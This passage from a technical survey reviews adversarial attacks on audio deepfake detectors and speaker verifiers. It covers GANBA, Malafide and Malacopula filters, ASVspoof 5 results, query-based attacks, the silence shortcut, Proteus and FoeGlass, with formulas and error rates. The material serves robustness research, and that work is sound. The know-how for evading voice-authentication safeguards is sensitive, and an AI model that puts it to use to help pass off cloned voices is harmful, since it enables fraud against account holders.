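To set the target t, Gomez-Alanis and colleagues take the detector's output for the original fake, replace the bona fide probability with ten times the largest probability, and rescale the result so that it sums to one. If the detector gives a fake a 5% chance of being bona fide and a 95% chance of being spoofed, the bona fide value becomes 9.5, the spoofed value stays at 0.95, and rescaling makes the bona fide target about 91%. With two output classes, every fake that the detector catches gets the same target. Unlike with PGD's loss, the attacker gains nothing by pushing the bona fide probability above 91%.

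The second term compares the altered fake with the original fake, not with the customer's voice. The generator therefore learns to preserve an imitation but not to improve it, and getting past the detector achieves little if the original fake did not sound like the customer. The small weight, β = 0.001, does not mean that the speaker term is unimportant, because x-vector distances and probabilities are on different scales.

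In the black-box version, the attacker sees only whether the combined system accepts or rejects each recording. The attacker uses those decisions as labels to train a student detector and a student verifier, then trains the generator against the students. Either model could have caused a rejection, but Gomez-Alanis and colleagues attribute every rejection to the detector because they assume the perturbation barely changes the voice.

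GANBA's main addition to ABTN is that it also trains the detector. Training alternates between improving the generator and the detector, as in any generative adversarial network. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues report that GANBA fools the combined system more effectively than ABTN.

### GANBA against FGSM and PGD

The target system had an LCNN detector followed by an x-vector verifier. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues perturbed only fakes and measured a joint EER that compares genuine customers with both human impostors and fakes. A recording rejected by either model received the lowest possible score. The table shows the black-box results with an LCNN student. The figures for the three attacks are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

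| ASVspoof 2019 task | No perturbation | FGSM | PGD | GANBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical access | 19.9% | 25.9% | 26.5% | 53.6% |
| Physical access | 13.1% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 43.2% |

With full access to the target, GANBA's joint EER was 27.6 percentage points higher than the best PGD setting's on logical access and 20.9 points higher on physical access. The student's design had little effect, as replacing the LCNN student with a squeeze-and-excitation network lowered the black-box figures by only about three points.

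GANBA seems to have preserved the imitated voices. In later tests on logical access speech, the verifier's EER was between 29.2% and 30.7% on GANBA's fakes and 30.6% on the original fakes.

These results do not show that a trained generator is generally better than PGD, because GANBA's loss also includes the verifier, while the PGD baseline attacks only the detector. A version of PGD that minimised both the detector and verifier losses might have closed much of the gap. GANBA also has no perturbation budget, though a larger budget would not necessarily have helped the baselines. Above ε = 2, FGSM and PGD sometimes did worse than the unaltered fakes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, PGD was most effective at ε = 5. Part of the reason may be that a large perturbation spoils the voice, which is reflected in a joint EER but not in a detector's EER.

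Both models took their features from the altered spectrogram, with no conversion back to audio. This is a particular problem for the physical access result. The fakes in that task are simulated replays, so their spectrograms already include the effects of a loudspeaker and a room. GANBA altered the spectrograms after those effects were added, but a person playing a recording to a microphone can change the sound only before it leaves the loudspeaker.

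### One filter for each synthesiser

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, object that attackers rarely have access to a detector's features. Malafide instead changes the waveform with a linear time-invariant filter. The filter is a list of coefficients m, and each output sample is a weighted sum of nearby input samples:

y[n] = Σ m[k] · x[n − k]

This operation is a convolution. For example, a simple filter adds a copy of the speech delayed by one millisecond. At 500 Hz the copy arrives half a cycle late and cancels the original, while at 1,000 Hz it arrives a full cycle late and doubles it. A filter with hundreds of coefficients can boost or cut many frequencies independently.

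Such a filter can only rescale and delay frequencies that are already in the speech. It therefore adds no hiss to the pauses, although an echo may run into them. It also works wherever the detector crops the recording, because delaying the input only delays the output. A PGD perturbation, by contrast, has to line up with particular samples.

Panariello and colleagues train one filter for each synthesis or conversion method, because each method leaves its own traces. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximise the detector's total score over many fakes from that method:

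maximise over m: Σ s(xᵢ * m)

Here * stands for convolution. A filter trained against RawNet2 for attack A10, one of the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation attacks, cut the speech most at around 450, 900, 1,300, 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. Panariello and colleagues take these frequencies as a sign of where RawNet2 detects A10's artefacts.

Malafide has no ε. To protect the speech, Panariello and colleagues hold the central coefficient at 1, so the original signal always passes through, and they limit the number of coefficients. These constraints do not make the change faint. The other coefficients start as random values between −√(3/L) and √(3/L), where L is the filter length, so their squares add up to about 1 on average, the same as the square of the central coefficient. At the start of training, the added echo is therefore about as loud as the speech itself, whatever the filter length.

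### Error rates under Malafide

The experiment used the thirteen attacks in the ASVspoof 2019 logical access evaluation set. Panariello and colleagues split the set in half, trained the filters on one half and tested them on the other. The detectors were AASIST, RawNet2 and a self-supervised detector built on wav2vec 2.0. The table gives EERs in percent.

| Filter length | AASIST filter on AASIST | AASIST filter on RawNet2 | AASIST filter on wav2vec 2.0 | RawNet2 filter on RawNet2 | wav2vec 2.0 filter on wav2vec 2.0 |
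|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| 65 (4 ms) | 5.54 | 8.94 | 3.63 | 15.59 | 8.33 |
| 129 (8 ms) | 8.15 | 10.21 | 1.76 | 20.71 | 9.53 |
| 257 (16 ms) | 9.73 | 9.72 | 0.97 | 21.46 | 6.81 |
| 513 (32 ms) | 13.87 | 11.18 | 0.19 | 21.95 | 6.98 |
| 1,025 (64 ms) | 12.71 | 15.81 | 0.15 | 21.91 | 12.30 |
| 2,049 (128 ms) | 9.36 | 23.93 | 0.26 | 16.19 | 10.91 |
| 4,097 (256 ms) | 6.62 | 19.18 | 1.80 | 11.92 | 11.15 |

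When the attacker had full access to AASIST, using one 513-coefficient filter for each spoofing attack raised the detector's EER almost twentyfold. PGD, which perturbed each recording separately, had a much larger effect in the purification study. Under the bell-curve model, AASIST would still accept about 60% of the filtered fakes at its original EER threshold. This estimate is rough because the EER pools thirteen spoofing attacks, which may have responded very differently to filtering.

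AASIST's error rate was 13.87% with the 513-coefficient filter but only 6.62% with the 4,097-coefficient one. A 4,097-coefficient filter can reproduce any 513-coefficient filter by setting the extra coefficients to zero, so the best long filter must be at least as strong as the best short one. Either training did not find the best long filter, or the filter it found worked less well on new recordings. The long-filter results are therefore not upper limits on the error rates such filters can cause.

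RawNet2 did badly whichever detector the filter came from. Filters made for AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to as much as 23.93%, slightly more than filters made for RawNet2 itself. Filters made for the wav2vec detector raised it to 12.00%. RawNet2 may simply be sensitive to filtering of any kind. A test with random filters of the same length would have helped settle this, but Panariello and colleagues report none.

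The self-supervised wav2vec detector was the most robust of the three. Filters made for it raised its EER to 12.30% at most, close to the 14.0% that Alavi later obtained with a learned filter on a similar detector. Filters made for AASIST never raised its EER above 3.63%, and several made the fakes easier to detect than no filter did. Every filter made for the wav2vec detector likewise lowered AASIST's EER, to 0.23% or less.

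Panariello and colleagues also tested 257-coefficient filters against each detector combined with a speaker verifier. The combined EER, which counts human impostors as well as fakes, rose from 1.23% to 11.21% for AASIST and from 2.62% to 6.96% for RawNet2. With the self-supervised detector it rose only from 1.46% to 1.57%, although the same filter had raised that detector's own EER to 6.81%. They attribute this to the greater distortion needed to fool this detector, which spoils the imitation of the customer's voice. In informal listening, the longer filters added audible reverberation.

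### Malacopula and the speaker verifier

Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, turned the same idea against the speaker verifier. Their filter raises the waveform to several powers, passes each version through its own linear filter and adds the results:

y = Σ cₖ * xᵏ, for k = 1 to K

Here xᵏ is x with every sample raised to the power k, and cₖ is the filter for that branch, tapered towards its ends. With K = 1, this is an ordinary linear filter like Malafide. The higher powers create frequencies that the fake did not contain, which a linear filter cannot do. For example, squaring a 200 Hz tone produces a 400 Hz tone and a constant offset. Todisco and colleagues consider the ability to create new frequencies a crucial benefit for imitating a voice.

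Malacopula's training minimises the cosine distance between the verifier's representations of the filtered fake and a genuine recording of the customer. This is meant to improve the imitation, whereas GANBA's speaker term only preserves an existing one. Malacopula needs a separate filter for every combination of customer and synthesis method.

Todisco and colleagues trained the filters on one verifier, CAM++, used a second, ECAPA, to choose among them, and tested on a third, ERes2Net. On ASVspoof 2019 speech, all three accepted more fakes, with the largest effect on CAM++. But the filters badly degraded speech quality. On an automatic five-point scale, most of the original fakes scored around 3 or 4, and most of the filtered ones between 1 and 2.

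AASIST detected the filtered fakes more easily for eleven of the thirteen attacks, and its EER rose only marginally for the other two. Todisco and colleagues were cautious about this result because the ASVspoof 2019 recordings are very clean. Malacopula's distortion resembles background or channel noise, so it might stand out less in ordinary recordings, such as those ASVspoof 5 later provided.

### Matched pairs in ASVspoof 5

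The seven adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5 apply one or both of these filters to the output of another attack. In their paper on the database, Wang and colleagues say that the organisers trained the Malafide filters on AASIST and the Malacopula filters on CAM++. They refer to the challenge's baseline AASIST when describing the Malafide target, so the AASIST results below are close to a white-box test. The RawNet2 results measure transfer, as do the verifier results, because the organisers' baseline verifier is an ECAPA model, not CAM++.

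The table gives EERs in percent before and after filtering, on recordings without a codec. For the verifier, a higher EER means more fakes pass as the customer.

| Filter | Attacks | RawNet2 | AASIST | Speaker verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malafide | A17 → A18 | 14.48 → 53.24 | 8.30 → 52.24 | 37.44 → 21.96 |
| Malafide | A09 → A23 | 16.79 → 25.08 | 7.14 → 30.02 | 16.97 → 13.33 |
| Malafide | A12 → A20 | 78.86 → 48.54 | 78.90 → 30.72 | 37.10 → 27.21 |
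| Malacopula | A22 → A31 | 18.72 → 32.39 | 8.05 → 24.12 | 13.72 → 28.39 |
| Malacopula | A25 → A32 | 20.48 → 29.58 | 9.76 → 15.98 | 3.51 → 17.02 |
| Malacopula | A26 → A27 | 36.31 → 37.94 | 20.03 → 22.91 | 6.01 → 23.42 |
| Both | A17 → A30 | 14.48 → 41.82 | 8.30 → 43.84 | 37.44 → 33.35 |

The pairs that start from A09 and A12 are less reliable than the others. Those two attacks belong to the development set, so the speakers change along with the filter. The other pairs come entirely from the evaluation set.

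The clearest result comes from comparing A17 with A18. Malafide raised AASIST's EER from 8.30% to 52.24%, a much larger rise than any in the 2019 experiment, and it transferred almost completely to RawNet2. But the filter also damaged the imitation of the target's voice, and the verifier's EER on these fakes fell by 15 points. Whether a voice login becomes less safe therefore depends on how it combines the two models. The organisers tested two combined systems, using a detection cost that covers both human impostors and fakes. The cost rose from 0.20 on A17 to 0.40 on A18 for a single network that performs both checks, but fell from 0.85 to 0.53 for a system that merges the scores of AASIST and a separate verifier. The merged system was barely better overall than the verifier alone, so its improvement on A18 mostly reflects the damaged voices.

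Malafide seems to have made A12 easier for AASIST to detect. A12 joins short pieces of the customer's real speech, and before filtering, AASIST ranked most of its fakes above genuine recordings. After filtering, the EER was 30.72%. The change of dataset probably does not explain all of this drop in EER, because A19, a similar but unfiltered attack in the evaluation set, had an EER of 62.60%. Filtering may have added artefacts to speech that had few, though this would be surprising because the filter was trained to raise AASIST's scores.

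In all three of its pairs, Malacopula raised the verifier's EER by 13 to 17 points and also raised both detectors' EERs. Todisco and colleagues had found the opposite effect on AASIST with clean speech, but they were right to treat that result with caution.

All seven filtered attacks sound poor: the filters hid the traces that AASIST relies on but left others that are easy to hear. Wang and colleagues used the output of an automatic speech quality estimator as a detection score. Without codecs, this score separated each filtered attack from genuine speech with an EER of at most 2.5%, while AASIST's EERs on the same attacks ranged from 16% to 52%. For A17, the estimator's EER was 23.0% before Malafide and 1.5% afterwards.

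### Conventional and neural codecs

The organisers applied the codecs to both genuine and fake speech, after the adversarial filters. The eleven conditions cover telephone and internet speech codecs, mp3 and m4a compression, recordings shaped by the measured response of real call set-ups, and Encodec, which compresses audio with a neural network. The next table shows how codecs change the filters' effect on AASIST, again as EERs in percent.

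| Filter | Attacks | Without codecs | With codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malafide | A17 → A18 | 8.30 → 52.24 | 19.18 → 49.08 |
| Malacopula | A22 → A31 | 8.05 → 24.12 | 20.81 → 28.59 |
| Malacopula | A25 → A32 | 9.76 → 15.98 | 24.77 → 20.53 |
| Malacopula | A26 → A27 | 20.03 → 22.91 | 35.17 → 29.20 |

Codecs made the unfiltered fakes much harder to detect but did little to remove the effect of Malafide. This is plausible because a codec must preserve most of the broad spectral shape of speech to keep it intelligible, and a filter changes that shape. The narrowband codecs, however, discard everything above 4 kHz, including any cuts the filter made there.

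Malacopula's effect on AASIST reversed in two of the three pairs. This may be because codecs already obscure the traces of synthesis, leaving the filter less to hide, while the filter's own distortion remains audible and gives the detector a cue.

Pooling coded and uncoded recordings can mislead. Wang and colleagues found that Malacopula generally failed to raise the detectors' EERs, with A31 as the only exception, but this is true of the pooled recordings and not of the uncoded speech alone. They also report that Malafide made one attack more effective against the verifier, because the EER rose from 16.97% for A09 to 27.13% for A23. Codecs, not the filter, account for that rise, since most of the A23 recordings have codecs and the A09 recordings have none. On uncoded A23 speech, the verifier's EER was 13.33%.

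Encodec was the hardest condition for the challenge entrants, whether on its own or after mp3 compression. Unlike older codecs, it uses a neural network to regenerate the waveform, much as a synthesiser's vocoder does, so genuine speech passed through it can contain artefacts like those in fake speech. In the 2026 evaluation, Wang and colleagues report a minDCF of 0.35 for the best closed-condition entry on Encodec recordings and 0.55 for the runner-up. When pre-trained models were allowed, the top three entries all scored below 0.2, and the median of the better half was 0.26. These figures pool all sixteen attacks, so it is unclear from them whether Encodec strengthens or weakens an adversarial filter.

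### Baselines and the best entries

According to the 2024 summary by Wang and colleagues, the baselines AASIST and RawNet2 had minDCFs of 0.71 and 0.83 on the whole evaluation set. The best entries had 0.24 in the closed condition and 0.075 in the open condition. The baselines and these entries differ in architecture, training data and the merging of several models, so the gap has no single cause.

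*Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) tested a slightly modified AASIST baseline, which still performed poorly against Malafide. Its minDCF was 0.428 on A17, 0.865 on A18, 0.994 on A20, and 1.0 on A30, which combines both filters. But some of its worst results were on unfiltered attacks, with a minDCF of 1.0 on A19 and 0.857 on A26.

In the 2026 evaluation, Malafide again raised the minDCF substantially between A17 and A18 across the better half of the closed-condition entries, while Malacopula did less damage. The top entry did better on A27 than on A26, so Malacopula's distortion may have helped it recognise the fakes. The hardest attack in this condition was A19, which uses a decades-old synthesis technique and no adversarial filter.

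In the open condition, where most of the strong entries used self-supervised models, the differences between attack types shrank. Adversarial attacks as a group were still somewhat harder to detect than the rest. The hardest single attack, however, was A28, an unfiltered public text-to-speech system, with a minDCF of 0.33, while A19 had become one of the easiest.

The best entry's pooled cost also limits how many of the filtered fakes it can have accepted. At the threshold that gives a minDCF of 0.075, its false alarm rate cannot exceed 7.5%. If the sixteen attacks contributed equal numbers of recordings and every false alarm came from the seven adversarial attacks, the detector would have accepted at most about 17% of the adversarial recordings. The true rate is probably lower, but it could still be high for an individual attack.

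### Fixed filters and attackers who adapt

The ASVspoof 5 organisers trained each filter in advance and applied it unchanged to the evaluation recordings. Every entrant therefore received the same files, which makes the results good for comparing detectors. The results also show how well a detector performs against an attacker who has prepared audio using AASIST and never adjusts it.

An attacker who adapts the filter to the target detector could do much better, as the 2023 results for the wav2vec detector show. A 1,025-coefficient filter made for AASIST lowered the wav2vec detector's EER from 1.01% to 0.15%, while a filter of the same length made for the wav2vec detector itself raised it to 12.30%. ASVspoof 5 also used 1,025-coefficient filters trained on AASIST, and most of the best open-condition entries used self-supervised models. The challenge results don't show whether these entries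 had low error rates because they resist filters in general or only because the filters were trained on a different detector.

Contributors who tuned their synthesisers against stand-in detectors could adapt only to a limited extent. They could submit up to 500 fakes per round and receive error rates for three detectors and a verifier. Wang and colleagues describe the use of this service as modest and say they cannot reliably estimate how far each attack was tuned, though they show the progress of three. The makers of A11 chose the synthesiser version that did best against the stand-in detectors, and those of A24 adjusted theirs to fool the stand-in verifier. Neither attack was especially dangerous. Without codecs, the baseline AASIST had an EER of 4.81% on A11 and 3.63% on A24. Stronger optimisation against the same stand-ins might have produced harder fakes.

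A fully adaptive test would train a new filter against each entry, then count how many fakes that entry accepts at its own threshold. The challenge's format rules this out because entrants submit only a score for each recording, not their models.

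## Black-box attacks that query or search

An attacker who can submit audio to a detector and see the result does not need a surrogate. In a score-based attack, the detector returns its score, so the attacker can measure how much each small change helped. In a decision-based attack, the detector returns only accept or reject. Most small changes leave that decision the same, so the attacker learns from them only near the threshold. An attacker can also use the detector's outputs to train an imitation detector, as in SiFMimicEvader, but the attacks below use the outputs directly.

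### Estimating a gradient from scores

The slope of the score in any direction v follows from two queries, one with the recording moved a tiny distance h along v and one with it moved the same distance back:

slope along v ≈ (s(x + hv) − s(x − hv)) / 2h

If v changes a single sample, this gives one entry of the gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that estimating the full gradient this way takes many queries. The image classifier Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. A four-second recording of 64,000 samples takes 128,000 queries per gradient, or 1.28 million for ten steps of PGD.

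Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the inputs at once. They drew n random directions u₁ to uₙ, measured the slope along each, and averaged the directions with the slopes as weights:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ (slope along uₖ) · uₖ

Each random direction is almost unrelated to the true gradient, so the estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out as n grows. The attack then runs PGD with the signs of this estimate.

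The table shows how much one FGSM step raises the score of the earlier linear detector, which has 64,000 weights of equal size, after a given number of queries. It gives each rise as a share of the white-box rise. In the first method, the attacker changes only the samples already measured.

| Queries | One sample at a time | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,280 | 1% | 8% |
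| 12,800 | 10% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 100% | 68% |

With few queries, random directions work much better because they give every sample a sign that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Using ten times as many queries then roughly triples the effect, and doubling the length of the recording doubles the number of queries needed for the same share. The poor surrogate described earlier needs no queries and agreed with the target on only 55% of the signs, but matching it with random directions would take about 2,000 queries.

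According to *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020), the number of queries any method needs to get within a fixed distance of the optimum of a smooth convex function generally grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If only a few inputs matter, the query count can depend mainly on those few. Detector scores are not convex, so these results are only a guide.

An attacker can stop as soon as the decision changes, long before finding an optimum. Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.2% of images against an Inception-v3 classifier with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to measure one exact gradient. An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by searching over fewer values. For a 257-coefficient filter like those in Malafide, measuring one coefficient at a time takes 514 queries per gradient, regardless of the recording's length.

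### Accept-or-reject answers

When the detector firmly rejects a recording, it also rejects every slightly altered copy, so the attacker can't tell from its answers which changes help. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore starts from an input that already gets the wanted answer and moves it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, where small random changes produce both answers. The attack estimates the gradient's direction by adding up the changes that got the wanted answer and subtracting the others. It then takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary closer to the original, and repeats.

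This kind of attack starts with audio that already gets the label the attacker wants, then uses its queries to make the change smaller. Its success rate therefore means little unless the experimenter also measures audio quality. *MixedTruth* measures both for HopSkipJump attacks on TruMix, the detector that judges voice and background separately. As in its transfer attack, it counts a recording as usable only if it gets the target label, keeps more than 80% of the words, and has a speaker similarity above 80% and an SNR of at least 20 dB. The table covers all 2,000 attacked recordings and, separately, the 500 that contain only synthetic speech.

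| Queries | Target label, all | Average SNR, all | Usable, all | Average SNR, speech only | Usable, speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | −1.2 dB | 0.13% | −0.4 dB | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 4.0 dB | 5.25% | 1.0 dB | 0% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 9.0 dB | 9.75% | 2.7 dB | 0.5% |

The attack worked best on real speech over a synthetic background, where 23.5% of the results were usable after 5,000 queries, probably because it only had to disguise the background. On synthetic speech alone, the transfer attack on TruMix worked better, with 2% of its results usable and no queries needed.

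The word test is strict. Even with white-box perturbations 45 dB below the signal, the speech recogniser recovered only 61% of the words on average, so many recordings might have failed the test without any attack. The test's strictness cannot explain the result for synthetic speech alone, where the average SNR was still 17 dB below the requirement.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked their image classifier using labels alone. They submitted many noisy copies of each image and substituted the share of copies that received the target label for the missing score. The median rose to 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with scores, and the success rate fell to 90%. Hiding the scores therefore greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not prevent it.

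### Query limits

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based attack with a fixed query budget and counts the attack as a failure if the budget runs out before it succeeds. An attack success rate is incomplete without the query budget, since the same method may fail with 1,000 queries and succeed with 100,000.

Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that price, ignoring the allowance, their median attack would cost about $28 with scores and $6,500 with labels only. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, a rate at which the attack would take about 6 minutes with scores and 25 hours with labels only. An operator can also look for long runs of nearly identical submissions. A voice login that locks an account after a few failures allows far fewer queries than any of these attacks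 use.

Query limits work best against attacks that adjust each waveform sample separately. An attack that adjusts only a few parameters may finish before it reaches the limit.

### SiFDetectCracker and the silence shortcut

*Yes, I Am Human* (Hai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a score-based attack called SiFDetectCracker. The name refers to "speaker-irrelative features", properties of a recording that are unrelated to the speaker. The attack adds background noise to a fake recording and silence before and after the voice. In each round it generates a batch of altered versions, submits them to the detector, and shifts the noise towards the versions that scored best. If none fools the detector, it makes the noise more variable and eventually lengthens the silence.

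They tested it on 195 fake recordings from ASVspoof 2019, each longer than four seconds, after removing the existing background noise. Deep4SNet turns a recording into a histogram image, while the other three detectors take the waveform as input. The table gives attack success rates.

| Detector | Noise and silence | Noise only | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep4SNet | 88.5% | 87.0% | 2.0% |
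| RawNet2 | 80.4% | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| RawGAT-ST | 75.8% | 1.5% | 49.7% |
| Raw-PC-DARTS | 84.1% | 10.2% | 70.2% |

The full attack averaged 82.2% and took about 22 rounds of 16 seconds each, or six minutes per fake. Hai and colleagues count rounds, not queries, but Kamel and colleagues call the attack "query-heavy". The silence-only version had a single number to adjust and needed an average of three to seven rounds on the three waveform detectors.

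Silence works because of how the training data were made. Genuine recordings usually include pauses before and after the speech, and voice conversion carries these over from its source recording. Text-to-speech systems tend to produce less silence. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) scored the 2019 evaluation recordings by their proportion of silence alone. This gave an EER below 8% on each of the ten attacks that use speech synthesis, and as low as 0.20% on two of them. On the three pure voice conversion attacks, the EER was 46% to 47%, close to guessing. A network trained on such data can do well on synthesised speech without learning much about how it sounds.

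They also attacked detectors without any queries by adding silence from genuine training recordings to the fakes:

- SENet's EER rose from 1.14% to 23.05%.
- LCNN's rose from 6.76% to 25.37%.
- AASIST's rose from 1.59% to 15.88%.

Under the bell-curve model, AASIST would accept about 56% of the fakes at its original EER threshold. The effect varied widely by attack. AASIST's EER rose from 1.24% to 36.4% on A10, a text-to-speech attack, but only from 1.69% to 2.44% on A17, a voice conversion attack. The effect also depended on what the silence contained. Silence taken from fakes had a weaker effect and even lowered LCNN's EER to 5.14%.

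Much of SiFDetectCracker's success may therefore come from this shortcut rather than its search. Comparing it with randomly chosen noise and silence of the same length would show how much the queries add.

Hai and colleagues tested whether detectors rely on silence by retraining them on 2019 recordings with the silence at the start and end removed. AASIST's EER rose from 0.52% to 24.02% on synthesised speech but only from 1.85% to 3.06% on converted speech, so the trimming mainly made synthesised speech harder to detect. Over all attacks, a self-supervised detector's EER rose from 0.22% to 7.97%, which suggests that it relied less on silence than AASIST did. Low error rates on the untrimmed 2019 data therefore overstate how well these detectors recognise synthetic speech itself.

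Added silence leaves the voice intact, so a speaker verifier should still accept it. Kamel and colleagues report an 82% success rate for one of the published attacks on complete voice-authentication systems.

### Proteus

Resemble AI built *Proteus* to test its own production detector. The system searches for chains of everyday audio processing that change the detector's score the most. Its library has 35 kinds of processing, including compression, reverberation, background music and simulated internet calls, with about 110 variants. Trying every chain of three would mean testing about 1.3 million candidates per recording, so the system extends only the most effective chains from each round.

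Before each query, a quality check discards the candidate if a speech recogniser's word error rate reaches 15% or if speaker similarity drops to 0.80 or below. The published run used four genuine and four fake recordings and generated 17,405 candidates. The check rejected 72% of them, leaving 4,847 to submit, or about 600 per recording.

The 100 largest score changes all came from genuine speech. The detector scores recordings from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake), and synthetic reverberation followed by Opus compression raised one genuine recording's score by 0.99. These errors are misses, in which genuine speech is labelled fake, so they would help someone discredit an authentic recording but not pass off a cloned voice. The paper suggests that processing leaves traces resembling the glitches of early speech synthesisers, but it treats the cause as an open question.

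With only four recordings per class, the 100 largest changes could come from one or two unusual clips. The ranking also does not show how often a processed fake crossed the threshold, so it is weak evidence that the detector's false alarm rate is safe.

The order of the steps seems to matter. In one chain, automatic gain control changed the score by only 0.13, but the MP3 compression that followed changed it by 0.51. The paper proposes a learning agent, still being evaluated, that would use such patterns to search longer chains. Resemble AI also retrains its detector on the chains that Proteus finds.

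### FoeGlass

*FoeGlass* searches for fakes by varying the text given to a speech synthesiser. A language model writes a short text and, where the synthesiser allows it, chooses settings such as speed and style. The target detector then scores the resulting audio. The language model's next prompt includes the most successful attempts and recent failures, with their scores. If a new recording is too similar to earlier ones, the prompt also includes a request for more variety.

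Each run generated 500 recordings per synthesiser, so it needed only a few hundred queries. The main experiment covered eight detectors built on two transformer designs, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST). In the baseline, the same language model wrote texts without seeing any scores. The table gives selected false alarm rates, averaged over five runs. For the last column, the starting prompt also included two successful examples and one failure.

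| Synthesiser | Detector and training data | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITS | ViT, constant-Q spectrogram, ASVspoof 5 | 17% | 74% | 81% |
| VITS | AST, ASVspoof 5 | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| xTTS-v2 | ViT, constant-Q spectrogram, VoxCelebSpoof | 2% | 81% | 96% |
| xTTS-v2 | AST, ASVspoof 5 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Kokoro-82M | ViT, mel spectrogram, VoxCelebSpoof | 0% | 8% | 40% |
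| Kokoro-82M | ViT, mel spectrogram, ASVspoof 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The search made a very large difference for some detectors and none for others. In the last row, it could not increase the number of fakes accepted because the detector already accepted every fake from that synthesiser.

Part of the increase occurs because the speech is new. The first detector in the table accepted only 0.35% of the VITS fakes in ASVspoof 5, some of which it had trained on. It accepted 17% of new VITS fakes without feedback and 74% with feedback. A low error rate on a dataset's sample of a synthesiser's output therefore does not show that the detector recognises everything the synthesiser can produce.

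The paper reports the transfer gains only as heat maps relative to each target's baseline, so a large gain can still mean a low success rate. In a further test on waveform detectors, AASIST's figure for xTTS-v2 speech rose from 15.2% to 42.2%. The table's caption labels these figures detection accuracy, but the text treats them as attack success rates.

FoeGlass is more useful to a tester than to most fraudsters because the wording comes from its search. The successful texts are mostly small talk about dinner plans, weekend trips and lost work. A fraudster who needs a cloned voice to request a particular payment cannot replace that request with the highest-scoring sentence.

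Results from Proteus and FoeGlass cannot be compared with an FGSM result at a given ε. Reverberation can change every sample by far more than a typical ε allows while leaving the words clear. FoeGlass produces a new recording each time, so there is no original from which to measure a perturbation. Their metrics also differ, since Proteus reports score changes for selected chains and FoeGlass reports the share of generated fakes that a detector accepts.

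## Which attack families raise error rates most

When an attacker has a detector's parameters and can submit a file directly, PGD raises the EER more than the other standard attacks. The rest of the ranking depends on how loud each attack's perturbation may be, whether the attacker has the detector's parameters, and whether someone plays the audio aloud.

### Eight attacks on the same detectors

Uddin and colleagues compared the most attack families on one set of detectors. They trained six detectors that take the raw waveform as input and six that take spectrograms. They used training data from ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, a collection of speech generated by audio language models. They tested the detectors on these datasets and on two not used in training, ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake.

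Four of the attacks are optimised using the detector's gradient. The other four are simple distortions that anyone could apply with an audio editor. The table gives the published averages for the raw-audio detectors across all five datasets.

| Attack | Settings | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 | 30% |
| FGSM | ε from 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.35 | 62% |
| PGD | ε from 0.003 to 0.06 | 0.09 | 87% |
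| Carlini–Wagner | c from 0 to 50 | 0.51 | 47% |
| DeepFool | Overshoot from 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.55 | 47% |
| Added noise | Standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.52 | 47% |
| Pitch shift | 1, 5 or 12 semitones, up or down | 0.57 | 43% |
| Median filtering | Windows of 3 to 9 samples | 0.59 | 42% |
| Quantisation | 4, 6 or 8 bits | 0.60 | 42% |

The two 47% figures for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool do not match the individual results behind them, which average about 49% and 45%.

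PGD produced the highest EER on all six detectors and on every dataset. FGSM came second on average, but median filtering, which replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbourhood, produced a higher EER than FGSM on two of the detectors.

The average EER under filtering also hides large differences between detectors. Filtering raised those two detectors' EERs from 32% to 70% and from 34% to 84%, but it made three others more accurate, lowering their EERs from 21% to 12%, from 27% to 22% and from 32% to 20%. The average of 42% is close only to the sixth detector's EER, so an attacker who chose filtering based on that average would have had an even chance of making the target detector more accurate.

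The choice of dataset matters as much. On ASVspoof 2019, the raw-audio detectors had an average EER of 10% before any attack. Carlini–Wagner raised it to 20% and DeepFool to 16%, but added noise and filtering raised it more, to 22% and 25%. On ASVspoof 5, the detectors started at 44%, close to guessing, and every attack in the table that can be compared raised their EER above 60%. Each overall average therefore partly reflects detectors that had already failed on unfamiliar speech before any attack.

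### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD increases the detector's loss as much as it can within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool instead search for the smallest perturbation that reverses the detector's decision.

For a fake x, Carlini–Wagner solves:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_spoof(x + δ) − z_bona(x + δ), −κ)

Here z_spoof and z_bona are the network's raw outputs for the two classes. The left-hand term keeps the perturbation quiet. The other term is positive while the detector still favours "spoofed", and c sets its weight relative to loudness. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches its minimum once the two outputs are equal, so the attack gains nothing by going further. A larger κ makes the attack continue until z_bona exceeds z_spoof by κ.

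DeepFool treats the detector as a straight-line function near x and jumps to the point where that line crosses the decision boundary. With g(x) = z_bona(x) − z_spoof(x), each step is:

δ = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂²

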